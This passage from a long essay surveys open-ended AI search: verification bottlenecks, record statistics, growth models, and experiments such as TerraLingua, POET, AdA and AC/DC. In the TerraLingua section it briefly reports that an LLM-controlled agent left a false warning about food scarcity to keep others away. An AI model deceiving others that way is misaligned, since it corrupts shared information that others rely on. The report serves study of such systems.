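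Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the difficulty of judging new ideas the "verifier gap", and they find two different problems in it. One is that testing an idea can take a long time, even when everyone knows what success would look like. A drug trial, for example, may need years to show whether the drug helps patients. A program that takes a second to test can go through 86,400 successive rounds of improvement in a day, while an experiment that takes a month allows only 12 in a year. Running many experiments at once tests more ideas in each round but doesn't add rounds.

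The deeper problem arises when no existing test can measure an idea's value. Cao and Yang are concerned with new concepts, such as entropy or the gene, which proved useful mainly in theories and experiments that nobody could have described beforehand. They propose that a concept is worth keeping if it shortens the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its definition, and if it makes some tasks solvable that previously required more effort than was available.

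The first condition shows why a test on today's tasks can give the wrong result. Suppose a concept takes 20 lines to define and saves 3 lines in every solution that uses it. With five such tasks, it saves 15 lines, for a net loss of 5. If five more turn up later, it saves 30 lines, for a net gain of 10. A verifier that tests only on the first five tasks will reject the concept, even though it applies its rule correctly. The problem is worse if people can't state the later tasks until they have the concept.

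Cao and Yang argue this from the history of ideas, without experiments, so they do not establish how often important advances are of this kind. Plenty of valuable work, such as proving a theorem someone has already stated, needs no new test. But if Cao and Yang are right about the rest, better versions of familiar checks won't close the gap, and a stricter filter could widen it by discarding useful concepts sooner.

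They suggest letting populations of exploring systems keep apparently useless concepts until a use appears, much as scientists follow their curiosity in directions that don't look useful. Novelty and the archive would then serve a purpose that selection can't. But this also brings back the problem of an archive full of failures. Keeping everything involves no selection, and a system with limited storage and attention needs a rule for what to drop. Any such rule amounts to a guess about a value that nobody can measure yet.

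## If every trial could be judged perfectly, how fast would the best result improve?

Suppose a perfect test measured the quality of every new design instantly and without using any resources. A search could then keep its best design so far and discard the rest without error. More novelty would never do harm, because an extra design could only raise the best result or leave it unchanged. How much it would help depends on how often a new design beats the best one, and by how much.

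The simplest model treats each design's quality as an independent random draw from a fixed distribution. It fits a search that generates new designs without learning from old ones, and economists use versions of it to study invention.

### Fourteen records in a million draws

A draw is a record if it beats every earlier one. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth draw has a 1 in n chance of being a record. The expected number of records in N draws is therefore

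1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577

*Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) shows that, for any continuous distribution, the expected number of records depends only on the number of draws. A million draws should produce about 14 records, counting the first draw. The second half of that search, with half a million new designs, should produce only 0.7 of a record. Going from a million draws to a billion adds about seven.

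The number of records still has no upper limit, so a search with a perfect test never stops finding better designs. How much they improve in total depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that covers exceptionally good designs.

### The shape of the tail

The table compares the expected best score from three distributions. The first spreads scores evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 1. The second is a bell curve, with scores measured in standard deviations above the average. The third is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of scoring above x is x^(−β) for any x above 1. Here β is 2, so one design in 100 scores above 10 and one in 10,000 scores above 100.

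| Designs tested | Expected records | Best with a ceiling | Best with a bell curve | Best with a Pareto tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.9999 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.999999 | 4.9 | 1,772 |

The expected number of records is the same in all three cases, so counting improvements reveals nothing about their size. With a ceiling, the first 100 designs get within 0.01 of the maximum, and everything after that has to fit into the remaining gap. (If the score is a success rate, the failure rate still falls about ten-thousandfold.)

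If scores follow a bell curve, the best score keeps rising with more trials, but more and more slowly. On an exam with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people would score about 138 and the best of a million about 173. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates how many draws it takes, on average, to beat a given score. It takes two draws to beat the average, about six to beat a score one standard deviation above it, and more than three million to beat a score five standard deviations above it.

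With the Pareto tail, a hundredfold increase in draws always multiplies the best score by about ten. More novelty keeps raising the best score because a few designs are far better than the rest.

A theorem in Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) implies that, after K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, up to a random factor. We can therefore estimate the best score as the score x that a draw exceeds with probability 1/K. For the Pareto tail, x^(−β) = 1/K gives x = K^(1/β). For an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the estimate is x = ln K. How fast the best score grows with the number of draws therefore depends on the shape of the tail.

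The shape also depends on the scale. One engineer might score programs by their speed and another by how many times the speed has doubled. The second scale is a logarithm of the first, so a Pareto tail on the first becomes an exponential tail on the second. Both engineers would see the same records but disagree about whether progress was slowing. The scale has to come from the task, for example from what a faster program is worth to its users.

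### More draws every year

Economists began using this model to explain why more research did not bring faster growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) starts from the fact that research employment in the United States had risen sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances.

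With a Pareto tail, steady growth in the number of draws offsets this difficulty. If the total number of draws grows by 4% a year and β is 2, the best result improves by about 2% a year. But if the number of draws per year stays constant, progress slows. The best result might improve by 41% between year 10 and year 20, but the next 41% would take until year 40. With an exponential tail, even exponential growth in draws adds only a fixed amount to the best result each year, so the percentage gain shrinks towards zero.

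Nobody knows whether the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail. Jones answers "Maybe", and is uncomfortable that a theory of growth should depend on it.

### Combining ideas

Jones offers the best argument that a large enough supply of novelty can overcome a thin tail. New ideas often combine earlier ones. The printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, so 20 ingredients give about a million recipes and 30 give about a billion.

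The best recipe keeps improving quickly, even though most recipes may be terrible, because there are so many of them. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". If quality follows a bell curve, the best recipe from 20 ingredients scores about 4.9, and the best from 80 scores about 10.3, so four times as many ingredients give slightly more than twice the score. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, the best score eventually does too, at half that rate. With an exponential tail, it grows at the full rate. In the words of the published abstract, "Pareto is not required" for exponential growth.

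Even with perfect judging, the speed of improvement depends on the tail of the quality distribution. Jones shows that if the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, growth accelerates without limit. If quality follows a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is much thinner than a bell curve's, the best score rises by only a fixed amount each year. If quality has a ceiling, the best result can't exceed it, however many combinations are tried.

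The number of ingredients also has to keep growing exponentially. In Jones's model it does, because the number of researchers grows exponentially. A growing population of AI researchers could have the same effect, but a fixed one would not. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) quotes a study of US patents which found that new building blocks were being introduced more slowly, while new combinations continued to appear. This slowdown need not stop growth in Jones's model, because a successful combination can itself become an ingredient, as semiconductors did for the smartphone.

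Patents provide some evidence for Jones's version. If each patent is a record, Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents, each a large improvement on average, while Jones's predicts a growing flow of small improvements. US inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. But they received 186,000 in 2019, which fits Jones's model better. Jones acknowledges that changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tail.

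### Who tests the combinations?

In Jones's model, each researcher can evaluate a limited number of new ingredients per year, together with every recipe they make possible. The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes and the 31st about a billion, yet the model assumes that both sets take a researcher the same time to evaluate.

Jones raises this problem and suggests that only good ideas take long to evaluate. People can reject chicken ice cream at once, and chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining billions of positions. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind. In the model, the number of record-breaking ideas grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so each researcher would need to study only a constant number of them closely.

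But someone or something must first find those few. One way is to test every recipe very quickly. A computer that tested a billion recipes a second would get through all the combinations of 30 ingredients in about a second. Sixty ingredients would take 37 years, and 90 would take 39 billion years.

The other way is to skip most recipes without testing them, as grandmasters skip most moves. This works in chess because similar positions often call for similar moves. But in Jones's model, the quality of each recipe is an independent draw, so a bad chicken ice cream is no reason to skip beef ice cream. His defence of quick evaluation thus relies on a kind of structure that his proof assumes is absent. Jones leaves recipes with related qualities for later research, though he expects his result to hold if the relation fades quickly enough.

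Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models researchers as creating new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses plant varieties. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates Weitzman's mechanism with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, researchers gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks gradual for several rounds and then explodes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar process, in which people combine or modify existing goods, to explain why the Industrial Revolution came suddenly after a very long period of slow change.

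The essay then supposes that testing a pair costs $1 million. The whole US economy of 2020, worth $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. That covers the 1.6 million pairs available in one round, but not the 153 million in the next. From then on, extra combinations make no difference, and progress depends on how fast the budget for tests grows.

If a constant share of pairs works, a growing economy can sustain steady progress, because successful ideas help pay for more tests. If quality follows a bell curve instead, progress slows because, according to the essay, the number of tests needed for steady growth rises faster than exponentially, while the resources to pay for them grow exponentially at best.

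### When ideas double and tests do not

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas in its first year and twice as many each year after that, while a laboratory can test only 1,000 a year. The tests are perfect, quality follows a bell curve, and nobody can tell which untested ideas are good.

| Year | Ideas so far | Tests so far | Best if the laboratory tested every idea | Best with 1,000 tests a year |
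| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.02 million | 10,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.05 billion | 20,000 | 6.1 | 4.0 |

In year 20 the laboratory tests about one new idea in 524,000, and the rest join a backlog. The results in the last column would be the same if the system had produced only 1,000 ideas every year. By then the laboratory can expect a new record about once in 20 years. If it could test everything, it would set about 0.7 records a year for as long as the doubling continued.

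The bottleneck matters even more when the tail is heavy. With the Pareto distribution from the first table, the best tested idea in year 20 would score about 250, while the best idea in the backlog would probably score tens of thousands.

A quick way to screen ideas before testing would help, but a screen of fixed selectivity gives only a one-time gain. If it reliably picked out the best 1% of ideas, 20,000 tests could find as good a result as up to 2 million tests of random ideas, raising the best score in year 20 from 4.0 to about 5.0. To keep up with the growing supply of ideas, the screen would have to become twice as selective every year. Where tests run on computers, the laboratory might instead double the number of tests every year, which would make the extra ideas useful again.

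### Building on earlier finds

Independent draws don't build on earlier successes. Suppose a design has 100 parts, each either right or wrong, and its score is the number of right parts. Random designs score 50 on average, and the best of a million scores about 74. Finding a perfect design this way would take about 10³⁰ draws.

A search that starts with one random design, switches one part at a time and keeps only the switches that raise the score will reach 100 after at most 100 switches. It scores much higher than the random search with far less novelty, since nearly all its designs are close copies of one another. It succeeds because each part contributes separately to the score. The Avida environment that rewarded only EQU gave no credit for partial success.

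Even a search that builds on its successes slows down if improvements become rarer. Suppose each improvement raises the score by 1, and the search runs a million trials. If the chance of an improvement stays at one half, the score reaches about 500,000. If the chance is 1 in n when the score is n, it reaches about 1,400. If each improvement halves the chance of the next, starting from one half, the score reaches about 19, only slightly more than the 14 records expected from a million independent draws.

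Counting records can give a rough idea of whether a search is doing better than independent draws. *Records in a changing world* notes that Olympic records fall much more often than independent draws from one distribution would allow. This may be partly because training methods build on earlier ones, and partly because a growing number of athletes means more draws. The count therefore has to be compared with the number of trials, not years. A search that sets 100 records in a million trials is almost certainly drawing better designs later on.

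### Economic models of AI research

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) applies Jones's theorem to AI. It suggests that AI could make ideas easier both to generate and to evaluate, so that the number of worthwhile draws grows faster than exponentially. Both changes are necessary, because if ideas only become easier to generate, evaluation is still the limit, as in the laboratory with 1,000 tests a year.

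Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a tool for finding useful combinations of existing knowledge. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that they expect AI to help for a time, but doubt that it can keep up with the growing number of combinations in the long run. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. In their model, the ability to search the combinations weakens as their number grows, and progress slows but doesn't stop. Jones points out that they prevent explosive growth by assuming that the benefit of extra combinations fades to nothing. Because the slowdown is partly assumed, the model can't show that AI will fail to keep up.

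In the growth model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the cost of selecting good ideas rises as ideas accumulate. Growth can accelerate without bound or be held back, depending on whether this cost rises faster than new ideas arrive. The paper also mentions that the energy demands of AI models may limit their ability to improve themselves.

In another group of models, research is a chain of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If having ideas takes 20% of a project's time and testing them takes 80%, instant ideas make the project only 25% faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks "weak links" and gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of work that people still have to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies people's capacity to check results as the scarce resource once machines can do the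 rest cheaply. It also warns against using AI to check AI, because both can make the same mistakes. Perfect judging would remove that problem.

Weak links can also disappear as AI takes over more tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a feedback loop in which automated research produces more ideas, which allow more automation. In all its scenarios, weak links delay explosive growth by decades. If AI eventually takes over every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, which can happen only in a model with no ceiling on what ideas can achieve.

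## When do new behaviours build on one another and carry over to new tasks?

The search that fixed a design one part at a time depended on retention, because it kept each success so that later steps could build on it. Transfer is whether a success also helps on a different task.

A system can retain its discoveries without being able to apply them to new tasks, and vice versa. A drawer of solved crosswords retains every answer, but it won't help anyone with tomorrow's puzzle. A cook who discovers a better way to thicken soup may use it on a sauce the same evening and forget it by morning.

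Skills are most useful when they are both remembered and needed for many tasks. Suppose a worker has 100 tasks, each task needs three skills, and each skill takes ten hours to learn. If no two tasks share a skill, the worker needs 3,000 hours of learning, however good their memory. If all the tasks draw on the same 12 skills, 120 hours are enough, but a worker who forgets every skill after each task still needs 3,000 hours.

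### Notes left in a simulated world

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers could switch retention off. Twenty agents, all controlled by the same language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They look for food, message their neighbours and reproduce, and they die when they run out of energy or reach 100 steps of age. They can also leave text on the grid, called artifacts, which other agents can read, edit or destroy. The language model never changes, so whatever the population learns has to survive in artifacts or pass from agent to agent in messages.

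The researchers ran five simulations of up to 3,000 steps in each of eight conditions. Other language models, which could not influence the agents, rated the novelty of each new artifact from 0 to 5 against all the earlier ones in its run and traced which of those it built on. The complexity scores came from four statistics of the text: how sophisticated its vocabulary is, how hard it is to compress, how poorly a language model predicts it, and how deeply its sentences are nested.

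| Condition | Difference from the core version | Artifacts rated highly novel | Complexity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core | None | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Creative | Instructions encourage creativity | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, longer memory | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Artifact cost | Writing an artifact uses energy | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Inert | Agents can't see existing artifacts | 0.12% | 0.60 |

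In the abundance and artifact cost conditions, the share of highly novel artifacts was about five times as high as in the core version, but complexity scores were lower. Agents in the abundance condition also built less on earlier work. Their longest chains of artifacts, each derived from the one before, averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the core version. The researchers conclude that the extra novelty was mostly noise.

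The difference in run length weakens that conclusion. Abundance populations died out after 419 steps on average, and core populations after 1,671. A short run has less time to build long chains, and the abundance chains grew faster, by about one link every four steps compared with one every ten in core populations. Novelty scores also have less time to fall in a short run, because the raters compare each artifact with everything already written. A note from the first step that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 for novelty, while a reminder at step 36 to record hazards near food scored 0.4.

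The inert condition gives cleaner evidence about retention. Its agents wrote many artifacts but could not read any. Although they still had messages, the chains stayed short, and their groups showed the least collective memory and division of labour.

None of these scores measures capability. The creative condition had the most complex artifacts, but its agents neglected food and reproduction, and the populations died out after 108 steps on average. This is barely more than one lifetime, so the elaborate texts probably came more from the instructions than from improvement over generations. The inert populations, which retained the least, lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average. Retaining more therefore had no visible benefit for keeping a population alive. The researchers suggest that agents with less to read had easier decisions, but with only five runs per condition, the difference could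 also be due to chance.

Individual artifacts sometimes helped, as when one agent left path markers that others later used to find food. But an archive can also preserve falsehoods. Another agent wrote a warning that food was sparse in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows that it hoped to keep the others away.

### Moving walkers between obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested how much transfer helps by disabling it. Their program, POET, pairs each obstacle course with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps.

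1. It makes new courses by altering existing ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It admits a new course only if the current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard, and gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. At regular intervals it tries the walkers out on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after a little training, the visitor's network replaces the resident's.

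*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) explains that a new course begins with a copy of the walker from its parent course. Skills can therefore pass from older courses to newer ones. The third step also lets them pass between courses on different branches, or from newer courses back to older ones.

In one run of POET, a walker learned a gait on a course with stumps that also worked better on flat ground. The walker on the original flat course had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a course with small stumps and gave it a copy of this walker. The copy kept tripping at first, but after several hundred more iterations it had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved it back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffling walker. With the same amount of training, the upright gait scored 349 on flat ground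 and the shuffling gait 309. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off and trained the shuffling walker for another 3,000 iterations, it hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues then ran POET three times without the third step, transfer. These runs solved no "extremely challenging" courses, meaning ones whose stumps, gaps and roughness were respectively at least 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those of a standard benchmark. The full version solved such courses in all three of its runs. The courses created and solved without transfer also covered significantly less of the range of possible courses. Both versions created new courses and trained on them, so the difference came from moving skills between courses.

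In each run of POET, walkers from other courses competed to take over a course about 19,000 times, and one succeeded about half the time. That figure probably overstates how often skills carried over. *Enhanced POET* (2020), on an improved version, reports that the original replacement rule was too lenient and sometimes let a walker take over because of a lucky score. A stricter rule produced equally varied and difficult courses with about 80% of the computation.

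Wang and colleagues also tried to solve some of POET's courses directly. Walkers trained from scratch usually learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. Training on a series of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target also failed on the harder targets. The comparison favours POET, though, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. If they had picked a difficult course in advance, POET might never have created it, and they acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target.

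### What a count of new courses can show

Enhanced POET introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to measure whether such a system keeps innovating. A course adds one to the count if it is neither too easy nor too hard when it first appears, judged against every walker the run has produced so far, and some walker later solves it.

The original POET's count of new courses solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because its courses consist of a few kinds of obstacle with maximum sizes and it gradually ran out of new ones. Enhanced POET draws the ground with small neural networks that can in principle describe any landscape. Its count was still climbing almost steadily when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, with a slight slowdown after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. The developers expect this count to flatten eventually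 too, once the walker's body can't physically cross any new courses.

ANNECS is stricter than a count of different-looking landscapes, because it excludes courses that existing walkers have mastered and courses that no walker ever solves. But it doesn't show that any one walker is becoming more capable, because different walkers can solve different courses. *Enhanced POET* reports that walkers tend to specialise, and *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes the method as an attempt to create specialists.

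The count can even rise because walkers fail to generalize. Suppose every walker memorized the exact positions of the obstacles on its own course. They might all fail a slightly rearranged course at first, then one might learn to cross it after a little more training, and the count would rise by one. Each new arrangement could raise it again. If a walker had instead learned to cross any course, the count would stop rising, because every new course would be too easy. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test the walkers on courses that played no part in their evolution.

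### An agent tested on unseen tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tested an agent called AdA on tasks held out from training. AdA is a single neural network that acts in a simulated 3D world. Many of the tasks have hidden rules. For example, two objects may be replaced by a third when they come close together, and AdA may have to find out which two. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and remembers the earlier attempts during the later ones.

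The world allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, from which the team sampled a large pool in advance, presumably the 25 billion variants that Hughes and colleagues mention. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach AdA anything, so the training program selects tasks at the edge of its ability. In one version, an archive of fixed size holds the tasks on which AdA seems to have the most room for improvement, and a new task enters only by replacing the task with the least.

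After training, AdA solved hand-designed tasks it had never seen. It typically experimented, found a solution and refined it within minutes, adapting about as quickly as trained human players. Training on a wide variety of tasks produced a general skill, not just a collection of specialists. The team found that this result depended on the size and complexity of the range of tasks, how tasks were selected, and the network's memory. A standard recurrent network, an older design that compresses everything it remembers into one running summary, could not adapt in this way.

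AdA's tests are also an example of transfer without retention. Its network doesn't change during a test, and the program wipes AdA's memory after the last attempt. If AdA were given the same task later, it would have to work out the hidden rules again. During training, AdA does retain what it learns, and skills also pass from one agent to the next because a new agent starts by imitating an earlier, smaller one.

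According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA gained skills on more and more held-out tasks during training. Its novelty plateaued after about a month, which suggests that surprising new skills were becoming rarer. Its performance may still have been rising, since an agent can keep getting better in predictable ways.

The held-out tasks took place in the same simulated world as the training tasks, and their goals were written in the same artificial language. AdA could therefore reuse what it had learned about moving around, combining objects and testing a guess. Its success is good evidence of transfer within that world, but much weaker evidence that it could learn tasks outside it, such as repairing a bicycle.

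### Does novelty make later adaptation easier?

Transfer can also work through descendants. A robot that can't do a new task may have offspring that soon can, and researchers call this capacity evolvability. Novelty search might increase evolvability, since a line of robots has to keep changing to stay novel. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023) point out in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* that the evidence for this is conflicting, as are the definitions of evolvability.

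In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux and colleagues measure evolvability by how widely and evenly a robot's offspring cover the behaviour space. They ran several kinds of search on the hard maze from Lehman and Stanley's experiments, made 5,000 mutated offspring of each robot they examined, and recorded where the offspring stopped. The offspring of robots from novelty search spread more widely and evenly than those from goal-directed search or random selection. This advantage persisted long after the search had reached every accessible part of the maze.

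The researchers' explanation is that novelty search keeps drawing the population towards emptier areas of the behaviour space, so the surviving lineages are those whose offspring can move far within it. To test this, they restarted the search with random robots and froze the set of earlier behaviours that defined novelty. The offspring of later generations then remained much less varied. When the set could change as usual, the variety soon recovered.

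In a 2014 maze study by David Shorten and Geoff Nitschke, however, populations that had evolved for fitness adapted better to a second maze than populations from novelty search. Populations evolved for fitness had also done better in an earlier experiment with two-legged walkers.

Both findings can hold because offspring can vary widely without being well suited to a particular new task. Suppose robot A's offspring stop in places spread evenly over 100 squares of a maze, while robot B's are spread evenly over only five of those squares. By Doncieux and colleagues' measure, A is far more evolvable. If the next task is to stop in a particular one of B's five squares, one in five of B's offspring will succeed, but only one in 100 of A's. If the task is to stop in one of the other 95 squares, none of B's offspring will succeed, but one in 100 of A's still will. Varied offspring are useful when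 the next task is unknown, but a narrower set of behaviours can be better if the new task resembles the old one.

Differences between the experiments may also have hurt novelty search in 2014. Doncieux and colleagues offer the following as possible explanations, not experimental results. The earlier study used a population of 25 robots, compared with 100 in theirs, and a maze with narrow corridors. If most mutants crash near the start, few reach a distant area, leaving little variety to select from. Novelty search may also discard a capable robot as soon as its behaviour becomes familiar, before it can produce capable offspring, whereas a search for fitness can keep that robot until a better one appears.

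Novelty search selects the individuals that behave most differently now, without checking how varied their offspring will be. A mutant may behave very differently from its parent but produce offspring that all behave alike. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that such individuals can also trap novelty search, much as a dead end close to the goal traps a search that selects for fitness.

### Evolving language models and tasks together

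Sakana AI's system AC/DC, described in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), applies an idea like POET's to language models. It starts with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base model, and creates new ones by blending the parameters of two parents and adding noise. A larger language model writes new tasks, with answers and code to mark the responses. The larger model also makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many models pass, or invents new variants. The system removes tasks that no model can solve.

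The system selects models by quality diversity, keeping the best model along with others whose pattern of successes differs from that of better ones. It can therefore keep a weaker model that solves tasks stronger models get wrong. One of the final models, for example, was not the most accurate overall but answered chemistry questions that none of the others could.

The main evaluation of AC/DC, unlike ANNECS, uses held-out tasks. After evolution ends, the researchers choose the three or eight models that together solve the most generated tasks. They test this group on standard benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, none of which guided the evolution or the choice of models.

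The main measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. The fairest comparison is with a control in which one of the original models answers the same question three or eight times. On average, coverage was 2.5 percentage points higher for groups of three models than for the control, and 2.0 points higher for groups of eight. Nearly all of that gain came from DeepSeek, one of the four model families tested, which improved by 9.4 points with three models and 7.0 with eight. The other three families gained an average of 0.1 and 0.4 points.

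A user normally wants one answer rather than eight candidates. When each group had to settle on a single answer, the researchers report that the average gain over the control fell to about 1 point, although the figures for the four families average nearer 2. Requiring a single answer matters even more in comparisons with GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that answered each question once. Groups of eight had 3.0 points more coverage than GPT-4o, but were 7.2 points less accurate when they had to give one answer.

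Some of what transferred was a tendency to write short answers. During evolution, AC/DC limited answers to 512 tokens (pieces of words), while the benchmark tests allowed 1,024. Dai and colleagues note that the evolved models tended to reach solutions in fewer tokens, whereas other models sometimes ran out of space and got no credit. Brevity helps when length is limited, but it would add little in a test without a limit.

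The best evidence that fresh tasks helped comes from a version whose models evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks. With groups of eight, it covered 3.6 points less of the benchmarks than the full system did. AC/DC also covered more (69.0%) than two earlier methods that evolved models on data chosen for particular benchmarks (66.5% and 65.4%). With groups of three, the differences were about a point or less.

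These gains come mostly from recombining skills that the original models had. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits evolution, because blending two models doesn't supply knowledge that both lack. The model that writes the tasks also stays the same. They suggest letting the evolved models write tasks and training them further between rounds, so that the models could learn things none of their ancestors knew. They also want much longer runs, to find out whether the rate of innovation stays steady.

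## Do evolution and self-play show that endless novelty brings competence?

Advocates of open-ended search most often cite evolution and self-play as precedents, and both have run for much longer than AC/DC. Evolution has been producing new organisms for more than three billion years. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, often millions of times. Both have produced great ability without anyone planning each step, but it is less clear how much of that ability came from constant novelty and how much from selection, the structure of the task or luck.

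### Complexity can rise without a push

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complex life could have arisen without any general tendency towards progress. He wrote in Scientific American that life had to start next to a "left wall", the lowest complexity at which an organism can exist. Some lineages later became simpler, like organisms that already existed, while others became more complex, and a few of these exceeded the complexity of any earlier organism. The maximum complexity of life therefore increased over time, although bacteria remained the most common form of life.

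*Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* retells Gould's analogy of a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement beside the wall of a bar. He can't pass through the wall, so he tends to end up further from it.

Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall and each moves one unit up or down at random on each step, except that a lineage at the wall can only move up. After 100 steps, the most complex lineage will be about 34 units from the wall, and after 10,000 steps about 340. The average distance will have risen too, from 8 units to 80, but the most crowded region will still be the one next to the wall. This model is the coin-tossing counter with a floor added. Its maximum can rise forever, but moving farther from the wall doesn't make a lineage better at anything.

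According to Beliefnet's *the accidental creationist* (2002), an essay by one of his critics, Gould allowed that the average complexity of species may have grown along with the maximum, but insisted that the growth was random and so did not count as progress. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), Gould also says that much of evolution has made organisms simpler.

### Arms races, convergence and fossil spines

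Arms races between species can give evolution a direction that a random walk lacks. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, describe how an adaptation in predators changes which prey survive, which in turn changes which predators survive. If faster foxes catch the slower rabbits, rabbits evolve to be faster, and foxes then have to be faster still to eat well. The two sides need not improve at the same rate. Selection for speed is stronger among rabbits, because a rabbit that loses a race dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal.

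An arms race can make both foxes and rabbits faster, even if foxes catch the same share of rabbits as before. But it improves only the traits that affect who wins. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives the race between parasites and immune systems as an example of selection that contributed nothing to intelligence.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar abilities, also suggests that these abilities did not arise by chance alone. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also use tools.

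Fossils allow a more direct test of the random walk, in which complexity should fall as often as it rises. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* applied this test to the spines of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a steady push towards complexity. In the models that fitted best, complexity stayed near one level and then shifted to another.

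Another test looks at the simplest members of a group. If lineages are only spreading out from a lower limit on complexity, some should stay near that limit, but if something pushes them all towards complexity, even the simplest should become more complex. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* used tests of this kind and reports a driven trend towards complexity in the genomes of one group of bacteria.

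*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* reports that several measures, such as the number of cell types, support a rise in maximum complexity, but that its causes remain "highly debated". In one explanation it reviews, organisms accumulate useless parts by chance, and other parts come to depend on them, so the organism can no longer lose them. Complexity would then rise without any benefit to the organism.

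Gould's wall argument also assumes a single scale of complexity. *Beyond the Second Law* objects that organisms can be complex in many ways, and *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* notes that changes at one level, such as genes or organs, often predict changes at other levels poorly.

In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, virtual machines evolved to move across icy ground, and their bodies became more complex as they travelled further. But the experiment selected them for distance, so it does not show that complexity or novelty would have improved their movement without that selection.

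### A copy of evolution without selection

Comparing an evolving system with a copy that has no useful selection can show what selection contributes. Bedau and colleagues did this in 1998 with Echo, a simulated world created by John Holland. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine which other agents they fight, trade with and mate with. Agents that gather enough resources copy themselves, sometimes with mutations.

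Bedau and colleagues gave each run of Echo a "neutral shadow", a second population whose members do nothing except be born, reproduce and die.

1. When an agent is born in Echo, the program picks a shadow creature at random to reproduce, with the same mutation rate as in Echo.
2. When an agent dies in Echo, the program picks a shadow creature at random and removes it.
3. In both populations, each genotype (a distinct version of the inherited string) has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it survives.

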